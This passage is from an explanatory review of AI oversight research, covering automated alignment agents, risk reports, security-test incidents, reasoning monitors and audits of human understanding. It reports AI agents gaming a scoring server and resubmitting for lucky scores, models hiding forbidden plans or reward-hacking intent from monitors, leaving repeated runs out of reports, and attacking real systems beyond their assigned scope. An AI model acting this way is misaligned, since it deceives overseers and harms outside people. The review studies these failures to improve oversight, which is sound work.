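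The filter needs a source of correct labels, and it becomes less reliable when the task format changes, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It might also fail on work that people can't check, as might the honesty detectors that Anthropic has proposed. Researchers outside the frontier labs can study how well such filters generalize, because all of these experiments used open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters.

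### Handing the search to AI agents

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* on an attempt to have AI agents invent better methods by themselves. The work came partly from Anthropic's fellowship program. The teacher and student were open-weight Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, small enough that each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered the least of the performance gap.

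Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers:

- training the student on all of the teacher's labels;
- training it only on the labels the teacher was confident about;
- drawing out the student's own judgments without using labels;
- training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge.

Their best PGR was 0.23.

They then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the same problem. Each agent could run experiments in its own isolated workspace, post findings to a shared forum and exchange code with the others. The workspaces contained no correct labels. Agents submitted their predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. The models and computing cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

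The comparison favors the agents in some ways. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would have put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also only tuned known methods, while the agents could try anything and build on the humans' versions. Still, few research groups could buy 800 hours of competent human work for $18,000.

The agents' better methods relied heavily on the student's existing knowledge. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's activations for a pattern that behaved consistently when the two answers were swapped. It gave more weight to examples where this pattern agreed with the teacher's label, then adjusted the student until its preferences no longer depended on the order of the answers. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how reliable the teacher was on each kind of example and combined the teacher's label with the student's initial prediction.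 Several successes came from directions the researchers had expected to fail.

The researchers gave each agent a different, vague starting point, such as looking at the student's internal workings or reweighting the data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR a little under three times the human one. The agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they couldn't run a quick test before committing to a full experiment.

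### How the methods transferred

Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods developed on chat preferences, with some retuning, to judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where the best human-tuned method scored about half as much. The other method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on programming. It relied on the student's untrained judgments, which were much less accurate for code.

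In the test closest to practical use, Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and data about which answers people find helpful. The method improved the result by only half a point, which could be chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that combines the teacher's labels with the student's first opinion, which had a PGR of 0.78. They think the model's first opinions were too weak to correct the labels, perhaps because the researchers asked it to choose between A and B without letting it reason. A single trial does not rule out that some of the methods would work on a larger model, but there is no evidence yet that any of them does.

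### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found several ways to raise their score without improving the training method. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. In programming, agents wrote tests and ran the code against them. They also sorted the solutions by which model had probably written them, since some models were right more often than others.

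The agents also exploited the scoring server. If the test has 1,000 questions and the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 percentage points, correcting one prediction raises accuracy by 0.1 points and the PGR by 0.005. An agent can therefore change one prediction, resubmit, and learn the correct answer from whether the score goes up or down. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. In another trick, they trained the same method many times with different random numbers and used the luckiest model to train the next.

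None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones as the researchers blocked the old ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work. The shortcuts also worked on a second test set, which had mathematics problems from a different source and harder programming problems, so it did not expose them.

Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but 0.97 may still overstate how well the remaining methods work. The agents could check their score as often as they liked, so even without cheating they would have favored methods that happened to suit those particular test questions. The transfer results are better evidence that the methods really work, because they come from tasks the agents had not used to develop them.

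Wen and colleagues released the agents' working environment, with the datasets, the code and the human-tuned methods, so outside researchers can rerun or change the experiment.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up on a different kind of problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked whether agents could train misbehavior out of other models. They chose ten failures that have public benchmarks, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (abandoning a correct answer to agree with the user).

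Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, training open-weight models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters. Each agent described its method in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, then checked that the code matched the paper, used no benchmark data and did not simply copy the behavior of a stronger model. Training took about 30 minutes on one high-end processor. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

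They scored each method on each benchmark by the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed, then combined its scores on three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean. The geometric mean discourages an agent from neglecting one benchmark to do well on the rest. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

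The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced misbehavior in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehavior. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

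Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas before submitting them, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which overstates their performance. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, but they think it supports a division of labor in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

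Much of the agents' work refined published ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same known technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Refining known techniques may be what a developer needs for a familiar failure, but it is weak evidence that agents could deal with a failure nobody has studied.

In a final experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is the closest either study came to a weaker model aligning a stronger one, but Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit used to measure its success. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement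 learning on other tasks, and they caution that the result does not apply to alignment as a whole.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to hide from the reviewer that its plan was forbidden. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but it warns that future models might not. Anthropic has released the code that runs the agents.

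### The objection that most oversight problems have no score

Anthropic says it chose the weak-to-strong problem partly because it was "unusually well-suited to automation". The agents could get an objective score for every idea. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important parts of alignment research have no such score. The paper comes from UK AISI, and one co-author is Geoffrey Irving, whose new organization, Resolution, is itself counting on automation.

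They criticize the plan to have each generation of AI agents do the research that shows whether the next is safe. Like Wentworth, they argue that this plan could end in disaster even if the agents are not scheming.

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, are "crisp", meaning that experts can agree on whether the result is right. Others are "fuzzy", though some of these, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, are still easy to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so researchers test for honesty, examine activations or experiment on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the powerful model.

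The PGR has this problem too. People designed it and have to decide what a PGR of 0.97 with two small models implies about supervising a superhuman model. Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will eventually design the measures as well. Any flaw in such a measure would affect all the research that optimizes for it.

Combining results is another fuzzy task. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model is scheming. Agents then produce ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, so that they are right or wrong together, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the probability at 33%. The company's conclusion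 could therefore be badly wrong even if each paper is sound on its own. Papers by copies of the same model are especially likely to share assumptions that nobody has noticed.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI agents' research would be harder to find than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would let the model under test know it is being tested. And agents produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

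In most sciences, experiments eventually expose such errors. Physicists believed for decades that a medium carries light waves, and the mistake did no serious harm before they corrected it. In alignment, the company might discover its mistake only after releasing the model.

Anthropic's experience with gaming supports part of this argument. The researchers did not foresee the tricks, but they could recognize them because the problem had known answers and the methods were simple enough to read. Neither condition would hold if an agent were judging whether ten papers add up to a convincing case.

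### The replies

Chen and colleagues respond that they chose problems where a benchmark decides whether a fix works, so an agent cannot succeed just by persuading a fallible reviewer. This is a fair defense of the experiment, but it largely concedes the objection, because people still have to decide whether the benchmarks measure what matters. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother measuring.

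Anthropic's more ambitious answer is that if agents find weak-to-strong methods that work across many subjects, developers could use those methods to train agents to judge fuzzier questions, such as whether a research project is well planned. The agents would then need a score only for the first step, finding the methods. Anthropic also suggests that running huge numbers of cheap experiments might make up for poor judgment about which ideas are promising.

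For the first of these hopes to be realised, the methods would have to transfer much further than they have so far. The best method's PGR was half as high in programming as in mathematics, and the only trial on a production model found no clear benefit. Researchers would also need some way to check the result on fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects finished after a model's training data ended, because the experimenters know outcomes that the data does not contain. They also suggest tasks like those used in sandwiching.

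### Research with a clear score can still be too hard

Agents can also fall short when success is easy to measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, which gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 a strong existing training method and asked them to invent a better one. People had recently invented one, in a paper neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

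GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, or 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed training. Even this improvement seemed to come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both models presented their methods as more original than they were.

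Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the human method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but gave up after some discouraging experiments. The models therefore had trouble carrying out ideas as well as thinking of them.

The contrast with Anthropic's first study is probably due largely to the standard of comparison. Anthropic's agents had to beat a week of tuning by two people, on a problem where known methods did poorly and left much of the gap to close. Epoch AI's agents had to match one successful invention, already selected as worth copying. One test cannot show how agents would do on other inventions, but it does show that a clear score is not enough for agents to succeed.

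The post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two cases without such a score. In each, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

These findings are compatible with agents speeding up research that people direct. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's estimate as progress at roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. By his summary, AI research done by AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the investigation,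 concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Owen and Bye also stress how fast the models are improving, and think models from a year earlier would have done far worse on their test.

METR's estimate concerns how fast models become more capable, and oversight research may not speed up as much. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and could be scored quickly on benchmarks. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and an agent would need many such runs to tell whether a fix had helped. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

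## How oversight works in practice

In most of the experiments on judges, critics and research agents, the researchers chose the task and knew the right answer. Inside a company, oversight can also fail because someone configured a test wrongly, left a group of AI agents unmonitored or approved code without reading it. Few researchers would think to build such faults into an experiment. Evidence about these faults comes from companies' own reports, outside reviews, incident investigations and public records of code review. It rarely includes a proper comparison group, and companies decide how much of it to release.

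### A company's case for its own safety

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is close in form to a safety case, with eight numbered claims and the evidence for each. It draws on all three grounds for assurance: limited capabilities, alignment and safeguards. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It considers its safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unnoticed misalignment that affects everything a model does. Control research is most concerned with this last case, so Anthropic's argument relies heavily on limited capabilities and alignment where safeguards would matter most.

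Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, points out that the previous edition of Anthropic's risk report had rated it very low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and the unpublished examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence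 suggested.

They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The weaker the methods are at detecting high risk, the less a "low" result should reassure a reviewer. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer starts with a 10% suspicion that the risk is high, and the methods give a "low" result 95% of the time when the risk is low. If they also give a "low" result 60% of the time when the risk is high, that result reduces the reviewer's suspicion only to 6.6%. If they do so just 5% of the time, the suspicion falls to 0.6%.

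A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities also has to be reassessed for each new model. The report covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July, and by the time the review appeared in October, the company had released more capable ones.

A model's record in use can provide some of the missing evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is good evidence against failures that ordinary use would often trigger, but much weaker evidence against misbehavior that occurs only when a model has a rare opportunity to do serious damage.

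### Incidents during security tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated, concealed their actions or pursued goals beyond the assigned task. It still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and kept pursuing the task recklessly.

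In a separate test, UK AISI deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. None included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic has since added such a test, but thinks other gaps in its testing are likely.

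The incidents were also hard to find afterward. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth, which dated from January, while collecting transcripts to show METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The search was thorough for this kind of incident, but the first scan would have discarded serious misbehavior that left no sign of internet access.

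Anthropic then tried to reproduce the behavior in simulations. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of its runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic can't tell how often they would do the same to a real target. Anthropic could repeat the simulations as often as it liked, but the incidents, though few and unplanned, are better evidence of what a model will do when the harm is real because only they involved real victims.

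### Reading a model's reasoning

Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, as the models had written in their reasoning. In September it withdrew that explanation as too confident. Researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 incident from intermediate points and edited the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

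Mythos 5's reasoning also misled a monitor. Anthropic uses a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 to check its internal use of its models for sabotage and extreme recklessness, and gave it transcripts of the incidents. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the instructions, the actions and their results. When it could read the reasoning, the monitor was in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy, who hears only one side.

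In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model wrote in its reasoning that it had harmed a real system, and the monitor flagged the incident. Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed it without that statement. Hiding the reasoning from monitors would therefore fix one failure and cause another. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate anything that either version flags, though this would cost more and produce more false alarms.

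Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers penalized a model during training when its written reasoning showed an intention to hack the reward. The model learned to hide the intention but kept reward hacking, so a monitor that looked only for open statements of intent would have recorded an improvement.

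An invented example shows why such a penalty can backfire. Suppose a shortcut always earns 1 point, while an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time and so earns 0.4 on average. Now the developer subtracts 0.8 points whenever the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut:

| What the model does | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
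| Takes a shortcut silently | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the penalty, honest work earns more reward than a shortcut the model discusses in its reasoning, but a shortcut it doesn't mention earns more than either. The model gains nothing by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning if there is no penalty. The penalty would work as intended only if the model never tried a shortcut without mentioning it, or if something other than its reasoning revealed the shortcut.

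Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong training pressure on models' written reasoning. Such pressure also occurs outside experiments. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic disclosed it had exposed its models' reasoning to grading.

If developers don't train on a model's reasoning, they have to discourage shortcuts another way, such as fixing the tests that reward them. They can still read the reasoning to find which tests need fixing. Repeated fixes may still select for models that exploit the tests without writing about it, though more slowly than training on the reasoning would.

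Even reasoning that nobody has trained against may be of little use to a monitor. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates several properties that are easy to confuse. Reasoning is visible if an overseer can read it. It is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A behavior is monitorable if a monitor reading what the model writes can detect that behavior more accurately than a simple baseline can.

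Li and colleagues had three open-weight models analyze programs for security flaws and used a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury was given the program, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For DeepSeek-14B's analyses, the jury's grades matched human labels 42% of the time, while grading every analysis as correct would have matched 53%. Across all three open-weight models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

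In one case, a model claimed that hidden characters in the middle of a piece of text could make a program overflow its memory. The jury unanimously accepted this, although the overflow could not happen because the functions involved all stop reading at the same character. The jury had enough information to reject the claim, and an independent human expert who received the same material did reject it. The expert also agreed with the original labels much more often than the jury did. The sample was small, with 54 to 59 graded analyses per model.

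Li and colleagues' second study shows that a monitor may succeed without using the written reasoning. The monitor correctly identified when a hint attributed to an authority had changed a model's answer, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well. Developers who rely on written reasoning should therefore run the same monitor with and without it to measure how much it adds, as Anthropic did with the incidents.

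### Whether people understand what they approve

Automated monitors pass their most serious alarms to people. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, about 50 cases a week reach human review at Anthropic. That is few enough for people to examine each one properly, but it means they depend on the monitors to select the right cases from an enormous amount of activity.

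People also have to approve the work that AI systems produce, which they can do without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In a randomized experiment that Bodkin and colleagues also cite, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the library less well and were worse at finding errors, and they did not save significant time on average.

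Frontier labs do not publish measurements of how well their staff understand AI-written work. Bodkin and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in public AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They studied pull requests from more than 2,100 projects run by 224 organizations. A pull request is a proposed change that other people can review before it is added to a program. They compared early 2024, before AI coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026.

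By the end of the study, at least 17% of pull requests showed signs of AI use. The share made with AI is probably higher, because many contributors leave no trace of using it. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024.

People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detected AI use, the same share as in early 2024. For AI-assisted pull requests, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But this difference disappears when every contributor counts equally, so it may reflect the habits of a few prolific contributors rather than a general tendency to review AI code less often.

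By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and 46% for the rest. Bodkin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention, but the growth in code could account for most of the drop. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before on 2.8 times as much code, the rate would fall to about 35% of its earlier level. The comparison is rough, because the growth figure covers only regular contributors, but it suggests that reviewers may be spreading about the same effort over more code.

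Oversight was weakest for the 42 accounts that Bodkin and colleagues call "fleet operators", which used automation to get at least 300 pull requests accepted in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30% by the end of the study. The final figure was about 40% among projects that were active throughout, so part of the fall comes from changes in which projects were in the sample.

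A count of comments is also a crude measure of understanding. A reviewer can study a change carefully and have nothing to say, or comment on its formatting without grasping what it does. Automated reviewers may have caught many small problems before a person looked. The data cover public projects, so they can't show how carefully frontier labs review their private code.

### Auditing human understanding

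Bodkin and colleagues propose to test understanding directly, with an oral examination called a comprehension audit. It would work as follows:

1. Independent auditors learn how the company's systems and research work, much as new technical staff would.
2. They follow the company's code changes, experiments and major approvals, and look for signs that people are paying less attention.
3. They select a "contribution", such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs.
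4. They study the contribution without telling the people responsible, then call them to a meeting at short notice. In about ninety minutes, the contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions.
5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the contribution until the problem is fixed. The contributors can appeal, and repeated failures bring wider restrictions.
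6. A review board looks for trends across audits and revises the grading standards.

At least one responsible person has to understand each important aspect of the work. The contributors need to understand its design, code and the process they followed thoroughly, and know its results well. They do not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably.

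The paper illustrates the standard with two fictional audits. In one, a team answers general questions about its system well but fails when a follow-up question exposes something it doesn't understand. In the other, a team has taken a shortcut to meet a deadline but passes, because it understands the shortcut and what it has put off.

A company would not need to audit everything to discover a widespread problem. If a share f of contributions would fail, and auditors choose n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

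1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but with a rate of 5%, it takes 90. These figures hold only if auditors recognize every failure they see. If they recognized only half, a true rate of 25% would look like 12.5%, and they would need 35 audits instead of 17.

Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a frontier lab. Bodkin and colleagues outline a three-month pilot with two full-time auditors and at least 22 audits, which would give a 90% chance of finding a failure if one contribution in ten would fail. They expect it to take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of the company's, not counting training the auditors and arranging their access. The auditors would need to be as technically qualified as the researchers they examine. A frontier lab could afford the pilot, but qualified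 auditors are scarce, and those who depend on a lab's voluntary cooperation may hesitate to fail it.

Grading is another weakness. Bodkin and colleagues call their grading standards immature, and would want two auditors who grade separately to agree at least 90% of the time. But two auditors could agree because both missed the same gap. If the pilot found few problems, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too easy to pass. The pilot could check this by including some people who had studied the documentation but not done the work, without telling the auditors. If they passed as often as the real contributors, the audit would mostly be testing preparation.

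An audit would also miss work that people understand but get wrong. The grading standards explicitly treat errors of scientific judgment separately, as something to raise in recommendations. A team could therefore explain every step of its alignment research and pass, yet still have reached the wrong conclusion, which is the outcome that Wentworth fears, as do Bowkis and colleagues. Audits would be more useful against the simpler problem of work that nobody understands well enough to notice a mistake.

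### Scalable oversight in production

Bodkin and colleagues state that there is "no documented case" of frontier labs using scalable oversight protocols, such as debate, in production. No clear counterexample had appeared by early December 2026. The debate training by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind was an experiment, and Anthropic's one trial of an agent-designed weak-to-strong method on a production model showed no clear benefit.

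The statement depends on a fairly strict definition, though. Developers routinely use AI feedback in training, and Anthropic has Opus 4.8 monitor the work of stronger models, so in that sense weaker models already oversee stronger ones. But they do it without an opposing debater or a critic to point out what the stronger model has left out, and the Mythos 5 incident shows one way this can go wrong. Companies also keep many training details secret, so a lab could be using a more elaborate method that it hasn't made public.

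### What companies disclose

A company that investigates itself can examine evidence that no outsider could collect, but it also chooses what to publish. Some of the most useful disclosures concern operational mistakes. Anthropic's August risk report revealed that one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. It also described AI agents that had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. Testing a working classifier or monitor would not have revealed either problem.

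However, published incidents include only what the company looked for, found and decided to release, so they are not a representative sample. A company that searches hard may appear less safe than one that doesn't search, so comparing incident counts across companies could be misleading.

Outside review helps, and can change a company's conclusions. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported its argument about the dangers of automated AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR later received much more information, including extensive private data, and agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. However, it thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

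Giving reviewers more access does not always give readers more evidence. Anthropic had the right to block publication of the review of the misalignment section or remove any passage from it, but did neither. However, Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only the company's own report. METR had far more access when it investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. But readers can't check whether they would have drawn the same conclusions from the missing evidence, much of which METR says was open to several interpretations.

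Redaction on this scale is avoidable. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity and not for METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that trusted reviewers can't yet replace public evidence. An auditor can verify a company's accounts because accountants agree on how to keep them, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't challenge the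 methods or improve them.

Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this information. A detailed list of a monitor's blind spots would help anyone who wanted to evade it, and future models might learn about them from their training data. But companies can often release the record of a particular failure without fully describing their defenses. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outside researchers can run their own monitors on it, with and without the model's reasoning, and see which ones detect a problem.

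## Designing an oversight study on a small budget

Running a new monitor on a published transcript is one of the cheapest oversight studies an outsider can do, because someone else has already produced the transcript. Other kinds of study need more money or time. In the table, the pay range comes from Carro and colleagues, the model-judge costs from Elasky and colleagues, and the training time from Wang.

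| Project | Skills | Compute | Access | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Complexity, game or learning theory | Little or none | None | None |
| Human-judge study | Experimental design, statistics | Enough to generate the debates | Recruitment platform, ethics approval | £10.40–£19.63 per participant-hour |
| Model-judge study | Programming, statistics | Paid use of hosted models, or a few rented processors | Publicly available models | $21–$184 per pair of models, with answers already saved |
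| Small training run | Machine learning engineering | About 67 processor-hours for a study with 46 runs | Open-weight models | No price given |
| Analysis of public records | Data collection, statistics | An ordinary computer, plus AI labeling if needed | Public data | None |

Wang's whole study would cost about $134 if the processor it used, an Nvidia A100, rents for $2 an hour. Letting AI agents search for new methods costs far more, about $18,000 in the study by Wen and colleagues.

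Researchers who run a human study have to pay for some answers they can't use. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 participants and kept 507 responses. Most of the people they excluded had failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Paying 690 people £15 an hour for a 20-minute session would cost £3,450 before platform fees.

### A test of whether a critic helps

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a critic helps a weaker open-weight model judge a stronger one's programs. Elasky and colleagues proposed that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they had only five pairs of models. A sixth pair would test their explanation, especially if the researcher publishes a prediction first. One critique per answer is enough, since rebuttals added nothing measurable in their study.

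The task should have answers that a program can check, and the stronger model should get a fair number of problems wrong, because a critic helps most when the answer is wrong. If the model solves 95% of 400 problems, it produces only 20 wrong answers. The stronger models in Elasky and colleagues' study solved between 60% and 74% of their problems.

A drawback of contest mathematics is that, if the answer key covers only the final number, a debate can count as a success even when the critic didn't check a key step. Elasky and colleagues found a case of this in pilot debates, where the final answer was correct but the critic had accepted its key step without checking. Hidden tests for programs come closer to measuring what the critic is arguing about.

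The researcher collects 200 right and 200 wrong answers from the stronger model. If the model solves 70% of problems, getting 200 wrong answers takes about 670 problems. A judge that always says yes scores 50% on the balanced set, instead of the 70% it would score without balancing. Wen and colleagues went further and balanced right and wrong answers at every level of difficulty in their programming data, so that a model couldn't score well by guessing that answers to hard problems were wrong.

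The researcher should also report what share of right answers the judge accepts and what share of wrong answers it rejects. Readers can then work out the judge's accuracy for any other mix of right and wrong answers. They can also calculate macro-F1, but because it changes with the mix, they would need to use the same proportions as Elasky and colleagues to compare scores.

The same 400 saved answers go through three conditions:

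1. The judge sees the problem and the answer.
2. The judge also sees the stronger model's defense of its answer. This is the consultancy baseline.
3. Instead of the defense, the judge sees a critique by a second copy of the stronger model, which may agree or disagree with the answer.

Nobody has to argue for an assigned side, and the stronger model should also be free to admit a mistake it notices while writing its defense. Elasky and colleagues' debaters could not change position during a debate, so this freedom would make the baseline a little fairer than theirs. The defense and the critique should have the same word limit. The judge should get two versions of its instructions, because simpler instructions halved the benefit of debate in one of the pairs Elasky and colleagues tested.

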